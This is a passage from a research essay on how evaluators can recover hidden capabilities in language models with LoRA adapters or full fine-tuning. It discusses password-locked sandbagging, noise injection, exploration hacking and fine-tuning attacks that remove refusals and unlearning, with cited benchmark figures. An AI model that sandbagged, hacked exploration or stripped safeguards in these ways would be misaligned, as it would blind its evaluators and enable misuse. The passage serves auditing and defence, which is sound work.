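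The results were similar on the models with trained-in locks. Training the selected heads brought the two password-locked models to 52.3% and 51.6%, well above both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken models it reached 57.1% and 39.2%, slightly behind full fine-tuning on one and ahead of both methods on the other. In another of the paper's comparisons, switching off selected heads without training them scored higher than LoRA and full fine-tuning on all four models.

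The head method's advantage may come partly from starting with some of the mechanism behind the sandbagging already disabled. A model with a LoRA adapter starts out identical to the locked model, so training has to remove the sandbagging. The head method's lead over full fine-tuning also depends on how many examples are used. With sixteen examples, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B did better, scoring 73.8% on MMLU against the head method's 71.5%.

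An evaluator can't always use this method, because it requires access to a model's internal activations, which a fine-tuning service may not provide. It also needs a sample of honest behaviour for comparison. The researchers got one using prefill, which had already recovered some of the hidden ability, rather than the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. If no technique recovers even part of the hidden ability, it becomes much harder to tell which heads to change. The researchers also introduced the method they favour, so an independent replication would be valuable.

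Still, the experiment with random heads is hard to explain if the number of trained parameters matters most. When an adapter fails to recover a hidden ability, using better examples or placing the adapter elsewhere is more promising than making a larger update.

### Adding noise to the weights

Evaluators can also look for hidden abilities without correct answers to train on. In noise injection, which Tice and others proposed in 2024, evaluators add random numbers to a model's weights at several strengths and check whether its score ever goes up. The idea is that deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is easier to disrupt than the ability itself, so the right amount of noise may disable the sandbagging first.

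Adding noise sometimes works on models that have only been instructed to underperform. In experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, it brought Qwen3-32B to 56.5% on MMLU, about the same as LoRA. But Mistral-24B reached only 33.0% with noise, compared with 64.9% with LoRA, and GPT-OSS-20B got slightly worse. Noise was nearly useless on the models with trained-in locks. The password-locked models scored about 16%, and the circuit-broken ones scored close to zero, probably because they no longer gave usable answers.

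Taylor and colleagues tried a version that added the noise through LoRA adapters, which an evaluator could do without changing the original weights. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. A model that scored 50% would rise to about 55% if it was sandbagging and 52% if it was performing well, and this difference is too small to identify a sandbagger reliably. For models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

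Noise injection also takes a lot of compute, because the evaluator has to repeat the whole test at many noise strengths and with many random draws. It makes most sense when nobody can write even one good example. When someone can, training on that example recovers far more capability, as with the 35-point rise on Oak's hacking exercises.

### Models that sandbag on their own initiative

A password lock is a simple rule trained into a model. A model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might decide case by case when to do so, and might also try to keep fine-tuning from changing its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that hidden capabilities may be easier to recover from locked models than from such a model. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the hidden capabilities in their experiments were probably unusually easy to elicit, because the locking process had trained the models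 to use them.

They tested part of this objection with a small model of 18 million parameters that learned to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some copies were locked after learning the task, and others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small. So fine-tuning can remove a lock that is more than a thin layer on top of a finished model, at least in a toy task.

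Supervised fine-tuning is also hard for a model to resist, because it makes the example answers more likely regardless of what the model would have written. But a model could perform well on material that looks like the training data and continue to underperform elsewhere. Oak did something similar, though not strategically, when training on one kind of task left its other behaviour unchanged. The best protection is to train on examples very close to the real test, then measure the model on new questions that don't look like the training set.

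A model has much more control in reinforcement learning, because it could fail every attempt on purpose. This is called exploration hacking, and it would leave the model locked, like the models that wrote random tokens.

These are reasons to trust fine-tuning less in general, but not to trust adapters less than full fine-tuning. If a model hides its successes, neither method has them to train on. The number of trained weights would matter if the sandbagging were so entangled with the rest of the model that only a large change could undo it. No experiment described here tests that directly. The closest used toy models that were locked from the start, but the researchers didn't try to unlock them with adapters.

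Locked models may even be harder to detect in one respect, because they underperform without having to reason about it. A model that has to work out when and how to sandbag may reveal this to an evaluator in its written reasoning.

Even if hidden capabilities are easier to recover from locked models, these models are a useful minimum test. A method that fails on a simple lock can't be relied on against a more sophisticated one, although passing doesn't guarantee success on a model that sandbags strategically. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning failed this test on the instruction-tuned Mistral model. An evaluator who used only those two methods would have reported a score of about 20% for a model that could answer half the questions.

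## Removing safeguards with small and full updates

Developers also suppress abilities on purpose, to keep people from misusing a model. If they release the weights, anyone can try to train the safeguard away, so a realistic test has to try the same thing. How much an update has to change depends on the kind of safeguard:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so an update only has to change whether the model answers.
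- Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge after the model has learned it. The knowledge may survive in a form the model no longer uses, or the training may have erased part of it.
- Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining. The model never learns the material, so an update has to teach it.

Eliciting an ability a model already has usually takes less information than teaching it a new one. Adapters should therefore match full fine-tuning at removing refusals, and fall furthest behind on models trained on filtered data. The evidence supports the first prediction well, but no published result directly tests the second.

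### Refusals

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2023 onwards that found small updates were enough to remove refusals. The best comparison with full fine-tuning is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences. For each model and method, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

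On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. The settings were tuned separately for each method, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain why the difference is so small. All 21 models, with or without defenses, scored at least 0.74 under the most effective of the benchmark's nine attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also ran LoRA on two larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. They didn't try full fine-tuning on the larger models, but it could hardly have raised the 0.93 score much.

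In the same benchmark, both full fine-tuning and LoRA made models more willing to answer harmful requests even when the training material was harmless. Tests of refusals should therefore cover ordinary customisation as well as deliberate attacks.

### Why compliance is a different measurement

A model that stops refusing may still give bad answers. The share of dangerous questions it answers correctly is

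$$s = c \times a$$

where $c$ is the share of questions it attempts and $a$ is the share of those attempts that are right. Removing refusals raises $c$, while eliciting a capability raises $a$.

In a hypothetical example, an adapter and full fine-tuning both raise $c$, the share of questions the model attempts, to 95%. The model with the adapter gets 58% of its attempts right, but the fully fine-tuned model gets only 20% right because the training damaged it. The two updates would score the same on a refusal test, even though the model with the adapter answers 55% of all questions correctly and the fully fine-tuned model answers 19%.

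Real models can suffer this kind of damage. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful-seeming version of Qwen3-8B without limiting the loss of general knowledge, full fine-tuning cut its score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. The model complied readily but would probably have been much less useful to anyone planning an attack. Their main comparison excludes models that lost too much general knowledge, though a model can pass a general test and still have lost a particular skill.

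The judge that assigns the harmfulness score considers whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds, so a detailed, confident answer with a fatal error could score highly. The near-tie between 0.82 and 0.81 is therefore good evidence that adapters remove refusals as well as full fine-tuning does, but weak evidence about which method elicits more dangerous capability.

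### Unlearning

Che and colleagues tested how well unlearning holds up by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then trying to restore the lost knowledge. They measured that knowledge with the biology section of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 70%. The table shows four of the methods. A recovered share of 100% means a return to the original model's 70%. The last column gives the quality of each model's conversation before any attack, scored out of 1, on which the original model scored 0.78.

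| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the strongest attack on the model's internals | Recovered share | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

Only TAR resisted the attacks, and the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. The attacks in the table include changes to the model's activations as well as fine-tuning, so these figures can't be used to compare adapters with full updates.

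Che and colleagues describe their fine-tuning runs as taking at most 16 training steps, though their list of settings includes some of up to 50. A single step of full fine-tuning raised the biology score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step could hardly have taught the model the answers to a test of more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

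LoRA and full fine-tuning both reversed unlearning, but not always on the same models. Across the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, the two methods' patterns of success were less alike than those of prompt attacks and activation attacks. The runs also differed in learning rate and amount of training, so the number of trained weights may not explain the difference. An evaluator who had used only one of the methods would have overestimated the strength of some safeguards.

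Using the better result from the two methods solves most of this problem. The better result matched or exceeded the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract, even from a model whose weights stay private.

### Knowledge the model never learned

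In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the third kind of safeguard by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded between 8% and 10% of all documents, many of them harmless, without noticeably reducing the models' ability in other subjects.

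O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards.

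Fine-tuning on unrelated text distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Unrelated text can't teach a model about biological threats, so the circuit-broken models must still have had that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues made the comparison needed here, with two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs for each model. But their plots combine all four runs into one average and standard deviation, so a reader can't tell whether full fine-tuning recovered more. If the full runs had reached 50% and the LoRA runs 30%, the plotted average would be 40%, though an attacker could get 50% by choosing full fine-tuning.

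There are good reasons to suspect that an adapter would learn less than full fine-tuning here. The 305 million tokens came from two passes through about 150 million distinct tokens, which would contain about 150 million bits at one bit of information per token. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of a model this size has roughly 35 million parameters and could store about 70 million bits. The adapter wouldn't need to memorise every word to learn the subject, but it has far less spare capacity than when it only has to undo a refusal. Adapters also fell furthest behind full fine-tuning when Biderman and colleagues trained on raw text, which is the obvious way to teach missing knowledge.

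The safeguard's resistance has also been shown only against low-cost fine-tuning. The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs (the processors used for training). Even if each run took that long, it would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. A well-funded adversary could spend thousands of times as much, and nobody knows how long the filtered models would resist.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology test, so a fine-tuned model could improve its score without learning any biology. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. They also found that filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied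 documents together. A test of filtering has to cover models with access to documents, because many real systems can search the web.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Few developers have published tests like these on their own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds no sign in public disclosures that the developers of leading open-weight models rigorously evaluate them after removing the safeguards. OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss this way in August 2025, before releasing it.

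Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, using the same system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests, such as difficult science questions, stayed about the same. They then trained it on biology problems, where it could use a web browser, and on hacking exercises, where it could use a computer terminal.

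The biology results show why compliance and capability need to be measured separately. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. Much of that increase must come from removing refusals, since a model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its capability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task where refusals had little effect.

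The original model never refused the cybersecurity test exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, which require many chained steps, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches.

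OpenAI's researchers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance them, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

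Their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss stands out from other open models, because they didn't give those models the same malicious training. But they also list reasons why they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself, including small training sets and simple tools. The finding covers only one model and the competitors available in 2025, so it can't support the release of a more capable model.

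Wallace and colleagues don't say in their main text whether they trained every weight or only an adapter. The difference may matter little for reinforcement learning, since grades carry so little information. It would matter more if an attacker trained the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues didn't try this, but they suggest it might produce further gains.

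They do offer some indirect evidence about filtering. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their usual size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data evidently did much less than the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so knowing only that data was "filtered" isn't enough to predict how well the safeguard will hold.

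### What resistance to one kind of update shows about the other

If an adapter removes a safeguard, the safeguard has failed, and there is no need to repeat the test with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning may still succeed where an adapter fails, because the adapter may have had too low a rank, been applied to the wrong layers, or lacked the capacity to store knowledge that the model never learned.

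Failing to remove a safeguard with full fine-tuning doesn't prove that an adapter would fail too. If no possible full update could remove the safeguard, no adapter could either, but an experimenter can only try particular training runs, and adapters take a different path through the possible weights.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, the method that held up in the unlearning tests, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the safeguard, and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress. This may stop attacks that change the weights in the same way as the simulated ones, but not attacks that change them differently. The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, and report that its robustness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning varied. So resistance to full updates doesn't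 guarantee resistance to adapters, even though adapters are more limited.

Even within one fine-tuning method, a defence that resists a weak attack may not resist a strong one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened LoRA attack on Qwen3-8B, and harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, none of the defences in that experiment kept harmfulness below 0.82. They also cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of training steps, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them.

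Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend limiting claims about safeguards to well-defined, rigorously examined threats. For fine-tuning, that means stating which weights the attacker could train, how much training they could do, how widely the testers searched for good training settings, and how capable the model remained afterwards. Another team can check and extend a claim such as "withstood rank-16 adapters for 10,000 steps", whereas many readers would take "tamper-resistant" to mean that the developer had also tried full fine-tuning.

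## What an auditor limited to adapters can conclude

Developers who let outsiders fine-tune a model have a practical reason to offer only adapters: full fine-tuning needs far more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a computer stores for every trained parameter in a typical setup:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16-bit precision.
- 2 bytes for its gradient.
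- 12 bytes for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its past gradients.

The total is 16 bytes, whereas a frozen parameter needs only the first 2. The table applies these figures to models with 70 billion and 1 trillion parameters, assuming an adapter 1% of the model's size and 80 GB of memory per GPU.

| | 70 billion, full | 70 billion, adapter | 1 trillion, full | 1 trillion, adapter |
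|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | – | 140 GB | – | 2,000 GB |
| Trained parameters | 1,120 GB | 11 GB | 16,000 GB | 160 GB |
| Total | 1,120 GB | 151 GB | 16,000 GB | 2,160 GB |
| GPUs needed | 14 | 2 | 200 | 27 |

These totals are minimums. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* documentation gives 16 to 20 bytes per trained parameter, depending on the number formats, so fully fine-tuning the smaller model could take up to 1,400 GB. Both methods also store activations. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the activations for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens take roughly 60 GB, or 8 GB if the computer recalculates most of them when needed.

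Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it. A developer that already serves a model to customers can therefore train adapters on nearly the same hardware. It can also keep one copy of the model in memory and attach a different adapter for each customer.

The saving in computation is smaller. For a weight matrix with $N$ rows and columns, processing a token takes $N^2$ multiplications. Training takes another $N^2$ to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and full fine-tuning takes a further $N^2$ to calculate the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips that last step but adds $6Nr$ multiplications for an adapter of rank $r$, so the ratio between the two methods is

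$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 8{,}192$ and $r = 64$, LoRA needs 68% as much computation as full fine-tuning, but it isn't necessarily faster. On eight GPUs, O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per training step for both methods, though their setup used only a small part of the GPUs' capacity.

### What leaves the developer's premises

How well a developer's weights are protected depends mostly on where the training happens, not on whether the auditor uses adapters or full fine-tuning. Training an adapter requires running the whole frozen model, so an auditor who trains on their own computers needs all 140 GB of weights with either method. If the developer runs the training and the auditor only sends examples and receives outputs, the weights stay with the developer.

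The methods differ if the auditor wants to keep the trained result, for instance so that another team can repeat the test. Full fine-tuning produces a complete working model, while an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model is a file of about 1.4 GB that is useless without the original weights. The adapter would still reveal the width of the model's layers, which Charnock and colleagues class as sensitive, though they note that evaluators may already be able to work out such details from a model's log-probabilities.

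To test for a dangerous skill, an auditor may also have to upload examples of it to the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that such datasets could help people misuse models if they leaked.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner, could protect both sides. But Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must handle large computations more efficiently before auditors can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at once. Adapters would be easier to fit into an enclave because they need less memory.

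### The access auditors have

Tinker, Thinking Machines' adapter-only training service, has a default rank of 32 and lets customers choose a higher one, according to the company's *LoRA Primer*. As a very rough rule, the guide recommends at least as many adapter parameters as answer tokens in the training data. A rank-32 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.3-70B would have about 414 million parameters, based on the model's published dimensions. An auditor with sixteen demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each would have 160,000 tokens, and so little reason to worry that the default rank is too low.

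Someone auditing a closed model can use only the access its developer provides. Charnock and colleagues' summary lists custom fine-tuning under the deepest level of access, but their detailed table divides it between two levels. The table puts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in the middle level, which they call grey-box access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that training is meant to minimise) in the deepest level, white-box access. It doesn't distinguish adapters from full fine-tuning, so an auditor could have "fine-tuning access" in this sense and still be able to train only an adapter.

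Auditors also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, sets a higher standard. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. It also requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, and to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks.

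But the Code's list of what evaluators should receive doesn't include fine-tuning. It covers activations, gradients, raw outputs, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, each "as appropriate". An outside evaluator could argue that fine-tuning is implied, because external evaluators are held to the same elicitation standard as the developer and are entitled to adequate access to meet it. A developer could reply that fine-tuning is only one of several suggested techniques. Charnock and colleagues believe that access without any fine-tuning matches current "best practice", which is one of the standards the Code uses to define appropriate access.

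The Code offers a way to decide between adapters and full fine-tuning, although it mentions neither. Signatories have to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If a company releases the weights, those people can train every parameter, so an adapter test alone is not enough. If the public can reach the model only through a service that trains adapters, an adapter test matches what they can do, unless somebody steals the weights.

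### Restrictions that can matter more than rank

Several common restrictions can hide more capability than a low rank does.

| Restriction | How it can hide an ability | What the auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sets the learning rate | A rate a few times too high can make every run fail | A choice of rates, or the provider's own search results |
| The adapter covers only attention layers | It learns less than an adapter of similar size on the MLP layers | Adapters on every layer |
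| Training accepts only example answers | Somebody has to be able to do the task already | Training on scores |
| The auditor gets one or two runs | An unlucky run looks like a missing ability | Enough runs to vary the rate and the random seed |
| The provider screens the training data | The auditor can't train on the dangerous task itself | An exemption from screening |
| The provider hides loss curves and intermediate copies | The auditor can't tell whether training worked | Both, for every run |

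Auditors who aren't allowed to use reinforcement learning can partly replace it with expert iteration, in which they upload the model's best attempts as example answers for fine-tuning. This requires only fine-tuning on custom data, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning requires control over the loss. Expert iteration still fails if the model never succeeds at the task.

Screening is harder to work around. In the auditing game, training on another subject didn't recover Oak's hidden hacking ability, and Taylor and colleagues found little use for anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests. A filter that rejected hacking examples would have left the auditor with only these two methods. The Code of Practice may help, because it bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs of external test runs without the evaluators' permission. If training examples count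 as inputs, a developer would need permission to screen them.

The number of runs matters most when results vary widely. Suppose a third of runs bring out an ability and the rest fail completely. A single run would miss the ability 67% of the time, five runs would all miss it 13% of the time, and eight runs 4%. Trying four learning rates with three random seeds each takes 12 runs. If each run takes a day, an auditor with 20 business days could do them one after another, but an auditor with only five would need to do three at once.

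Loss curves help an auditor tell a failed run from a missing ability. If the training loss never falls, the model learned nothing from the examples, and its test score is weak evidence of what it could do. The curves can also help show whether the adapter's rank is too low. According to Thinking Machines Lab's guide, runs with different ranks but the same learning rate should have identical curves for the first few steps. If a low-rank run later falls behind a higher-rank one, its adapter probably has too little capacity.

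Intermediate copies matter because long training can damage a model. O'Neill and colleagues tested how well Qwen3-8B followed instructions, such as requests for a particular format. It scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on customer support data, and 0.34 after eight. Training with adapters caused similar damage. If a service always trained for eight epochs and returned only the final model, that model might fail an auditor's test of a dangerous task mainly because it had stopped following instructions.

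### Reading a success

If an adapted model passes a dangerous-capability test on fresh questions, the auditor has shown that a small update is enough to elicit the capability and doesn't need to repeat the test with full fine-tuning.

The auditor can also estimate how many examples and how much expert time and computation someone else would need to get the same result. That estimate applies only to people with similar access. If the auditor trained a version of the model without safeguards, or had an exemption from data screening, an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the work with any amount of resources, though someone with the weights could.

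The auditor should report the number and content of the training examples along with the score, because a success alone doesn't show whether training elicited the ability or taught it.

### Reading a failure

How much a failure lowers the probability of a dangerous ability depends on how often the auditor's setup works. If a success always indicates a real ability, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

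- $p$ is the probability, before the test, that training could bring the model to the dangerous level.
- $s$ is the probability that this setup would reach that level if the model could get there.

Suppose the prior probability $p$ that the model has the skill is 30%, and let $s$ be the probability that the adapter elicits the skill if the model has it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill falls to 4% if $s$ is 90%, to 18% if $s$ is 50%, and only to 28% if $s$ is 10%. An auditor who has never seen the setup succeed has no good grounds for assuming that $s$ is high, so a failure to elicit the skill may be very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

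The auditor can estimate $s$ with a positive control, a test whose right answer is known in advance. For example, the developer could password-lock a copy of the model on a similar but harmless task and let the auditor try to recover the locked ability without the password. The auditor should use the same service, number of examples and time limit as in the real test. If the control fails, the auditor can conclude almost nothing from a failure on the dangerous task.

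One successful control doesn't show that the setup is reliable. Even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a fairly low success rate, because a setup that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about 5% of the time. If $s$ is 55%, a failure in the example above would leave a 16% probability that the model has the dangerous ability. A password-locked control may also be easier than the real case, which would make the true $s$ even lower.

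### Calibrating adapters against full fine-tuning

A positive control shows whether the setup works, but not how many points the adapter costs. Since the auditor can't run full fine-tuning, the developer would have to measure that difference for them. They could do it like this:

1. The auditor picks several harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous one, such as planning ordinary laboratory work instead of work with pathogens.
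2. The developer trains a comparable model on each task with both methods, using the same examples. The adapter runs go through the auditor's service with the auditor's settings, and both methods get an equally thorough search for a good learning rate.
3. The auditor scores all the resulting models and calculates the adapter's recovered share on each task, with full fine-tuning's score as the ceiling.
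4. The auditor trains an adapter on the dangerous task and uses the recovered shares to estimate what full fine-tuning would have scored.

The estimate is

$$\hat{F} = S_0 + \frac{S_A - S_0}{\rho}$$

where $S_0$ is the score before training, $S_A$ is the adapter's score, $\rho$ is the recovered share and $\hat{F}$ is the estimated score for full fine-tuning.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. The developer has promised to withhold any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous laboratory skills, and the calibration gives these results:

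| Harmless task | Before | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning laboratory work | 20 | 44 | 46 | 92% |
| Finding network faults | 30 | 51 | 60 | 70% |
| Interpreting protein data | 25 | 53 | 55 | 93% |
| Repairing code | 35 | 59 | 65 | 80% |
| Answering questions from papers | 40 | 58 | 58 | 100% |

On the dangerous-capability test, the model scores 22 before training and 43 with the adapter, a gain of 21 points. If the adapter achieves 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning, the median share, full fine-tuning would score about 45. At the lowest share, 70%, it would score 22 + 21/0.70 = 52, which is over the threshold. The auditor should report the adapter's score of 43 and, for full fine-tuning, both the estimate of 45 and the range of 43 to 52, because the median estimate alone would hide the possibility that the model is over the threshold.

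Even 52 isn't a safe upper limit. If the dangerous task is like a random draw from the same pool as the five harmless ones, there is a one in six chance that its recovered share is lower than all of theirs. With 19 harmless tasks, the chance would be one in 20. The shares are also unreliable when full fine-tuning gains only a few points, because a small error in either score then changes the ratio a lot. The auditor should therefore choose tasks that leave plenty of room for improvement.

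### When a calibration misleads

The largest error would come from calibrating on skills the model already has when the dangerous task requires new knowledge. Biderman and colleagues found that rank-256 adapters recovered 97% of full fine-tuning's gain on mathematics questions but only 39% on mathematical web pages. If an adapter gained 10 points, an auditor would estimate full fine-tuning's gain at about 10 points using the first ratio and about 26 using the second. A developer that filtered dangerous documents out of the pretraining data should therefore calibrate on harmless knowledge filtered out in the same way.

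Calibration also can't correct for a complete failure. If the adapter gains nothing on the dangerous task, $S_A - S_0$ is zero and the estimate equals the starting score, whatever the recovered share. A bad learning rate or successful sandbagging could produce that result. The auditor then needs the positive control, which should hide an ability close to the one under test, because a model that sandbags only on dangerous tasks will behave normally on harmless ones.

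Developers also have an incentive to make adapters look good, and they can do so by training the full model badly. In the invented example, if a poor learning rate had lowered full fine-tuning's score at finding network faults from 60 to 52, the recovered share would have risen from 70% to 95%. The lowest share would then be 80%, and the top of the range for the dangerous test would fall from 52 to 48, below the threshold. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including the learning rate searches.

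A calibration on a smaller model may not carry over to a larger one. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the share recovered by adapters shrinks as models grow, though their runs used default settings. The developer can avoid this problem by calibrating on the audited model itself, using harmless tasks. This costs more, but the developer already has the weights and the equipment.

### Full fine-tuning or better demonstrations

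The case for prioritizing access to full fine-tuning is strongest when the developer plans to release the weights, since anyone could then fully fine-tune the model. It is also strong when safety depends on the model lacking certain knowledge, because restoring it may take more data than an adapter can absorb. Full fine-tuning and adapters sometimes succeed on different models, as in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, so trying both gives a better lower bound on capability.

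Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an auditor's request for full fine-tuning. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, a day of full fine-tuning on the minimum number of GPUs would cost about $1,300 for the 70-billion-parameter model and $19,000 for the trillion-parameter model, compared with about $200 and $2,600 for adapters. Security isn't a strong objection either, because the developer can run the training itself and give the auditor access only to the outputs. The engineering work and the demand on scarce GPUs shortly before a release are more serious obstacles.

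Asking for better demonstrations can still be wiser than asking for full fine-tuning, because they often raise the score more. In Niyigaba and colleagues' sandbagging experiments, for example, Qwen3-32B gained more from twelve extra examples than from the switch to full fine-tuning. Training every weight on poor demonstrations just teaches the model to imitate them more closely.

Good demonstrations are expensive. Sixteen examples that each take an expert a day would cost $16,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day, about as much as a day of full fine-tuning on the trillion-parameter model. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team up to 16 demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. Somebody auditing the most capable model available has no stronger model to provide demonstrations and would need human experts or the model's own best attempts.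 For tasks that no expert can demonstrate well, access to reinforcement learning may be more useful than either full fine-tuning or extra examples.

In most audits of closed models, it makes sense to ask first for unscreened training data, control over the learning rate and enough runs, and to spend the auditor's own effort on demonstrations. Full fine-tuning is worth pressing for when it could change the decision. In the invented example, the range of 43 to 52 includes the threshold of 50, so one well-run full fine-tuning test could settle whether the developer has to withhold the model. With a threshold of 70, the test would probably make no difference, and the auditor could spend the time looking for a better way to elicit the skill.
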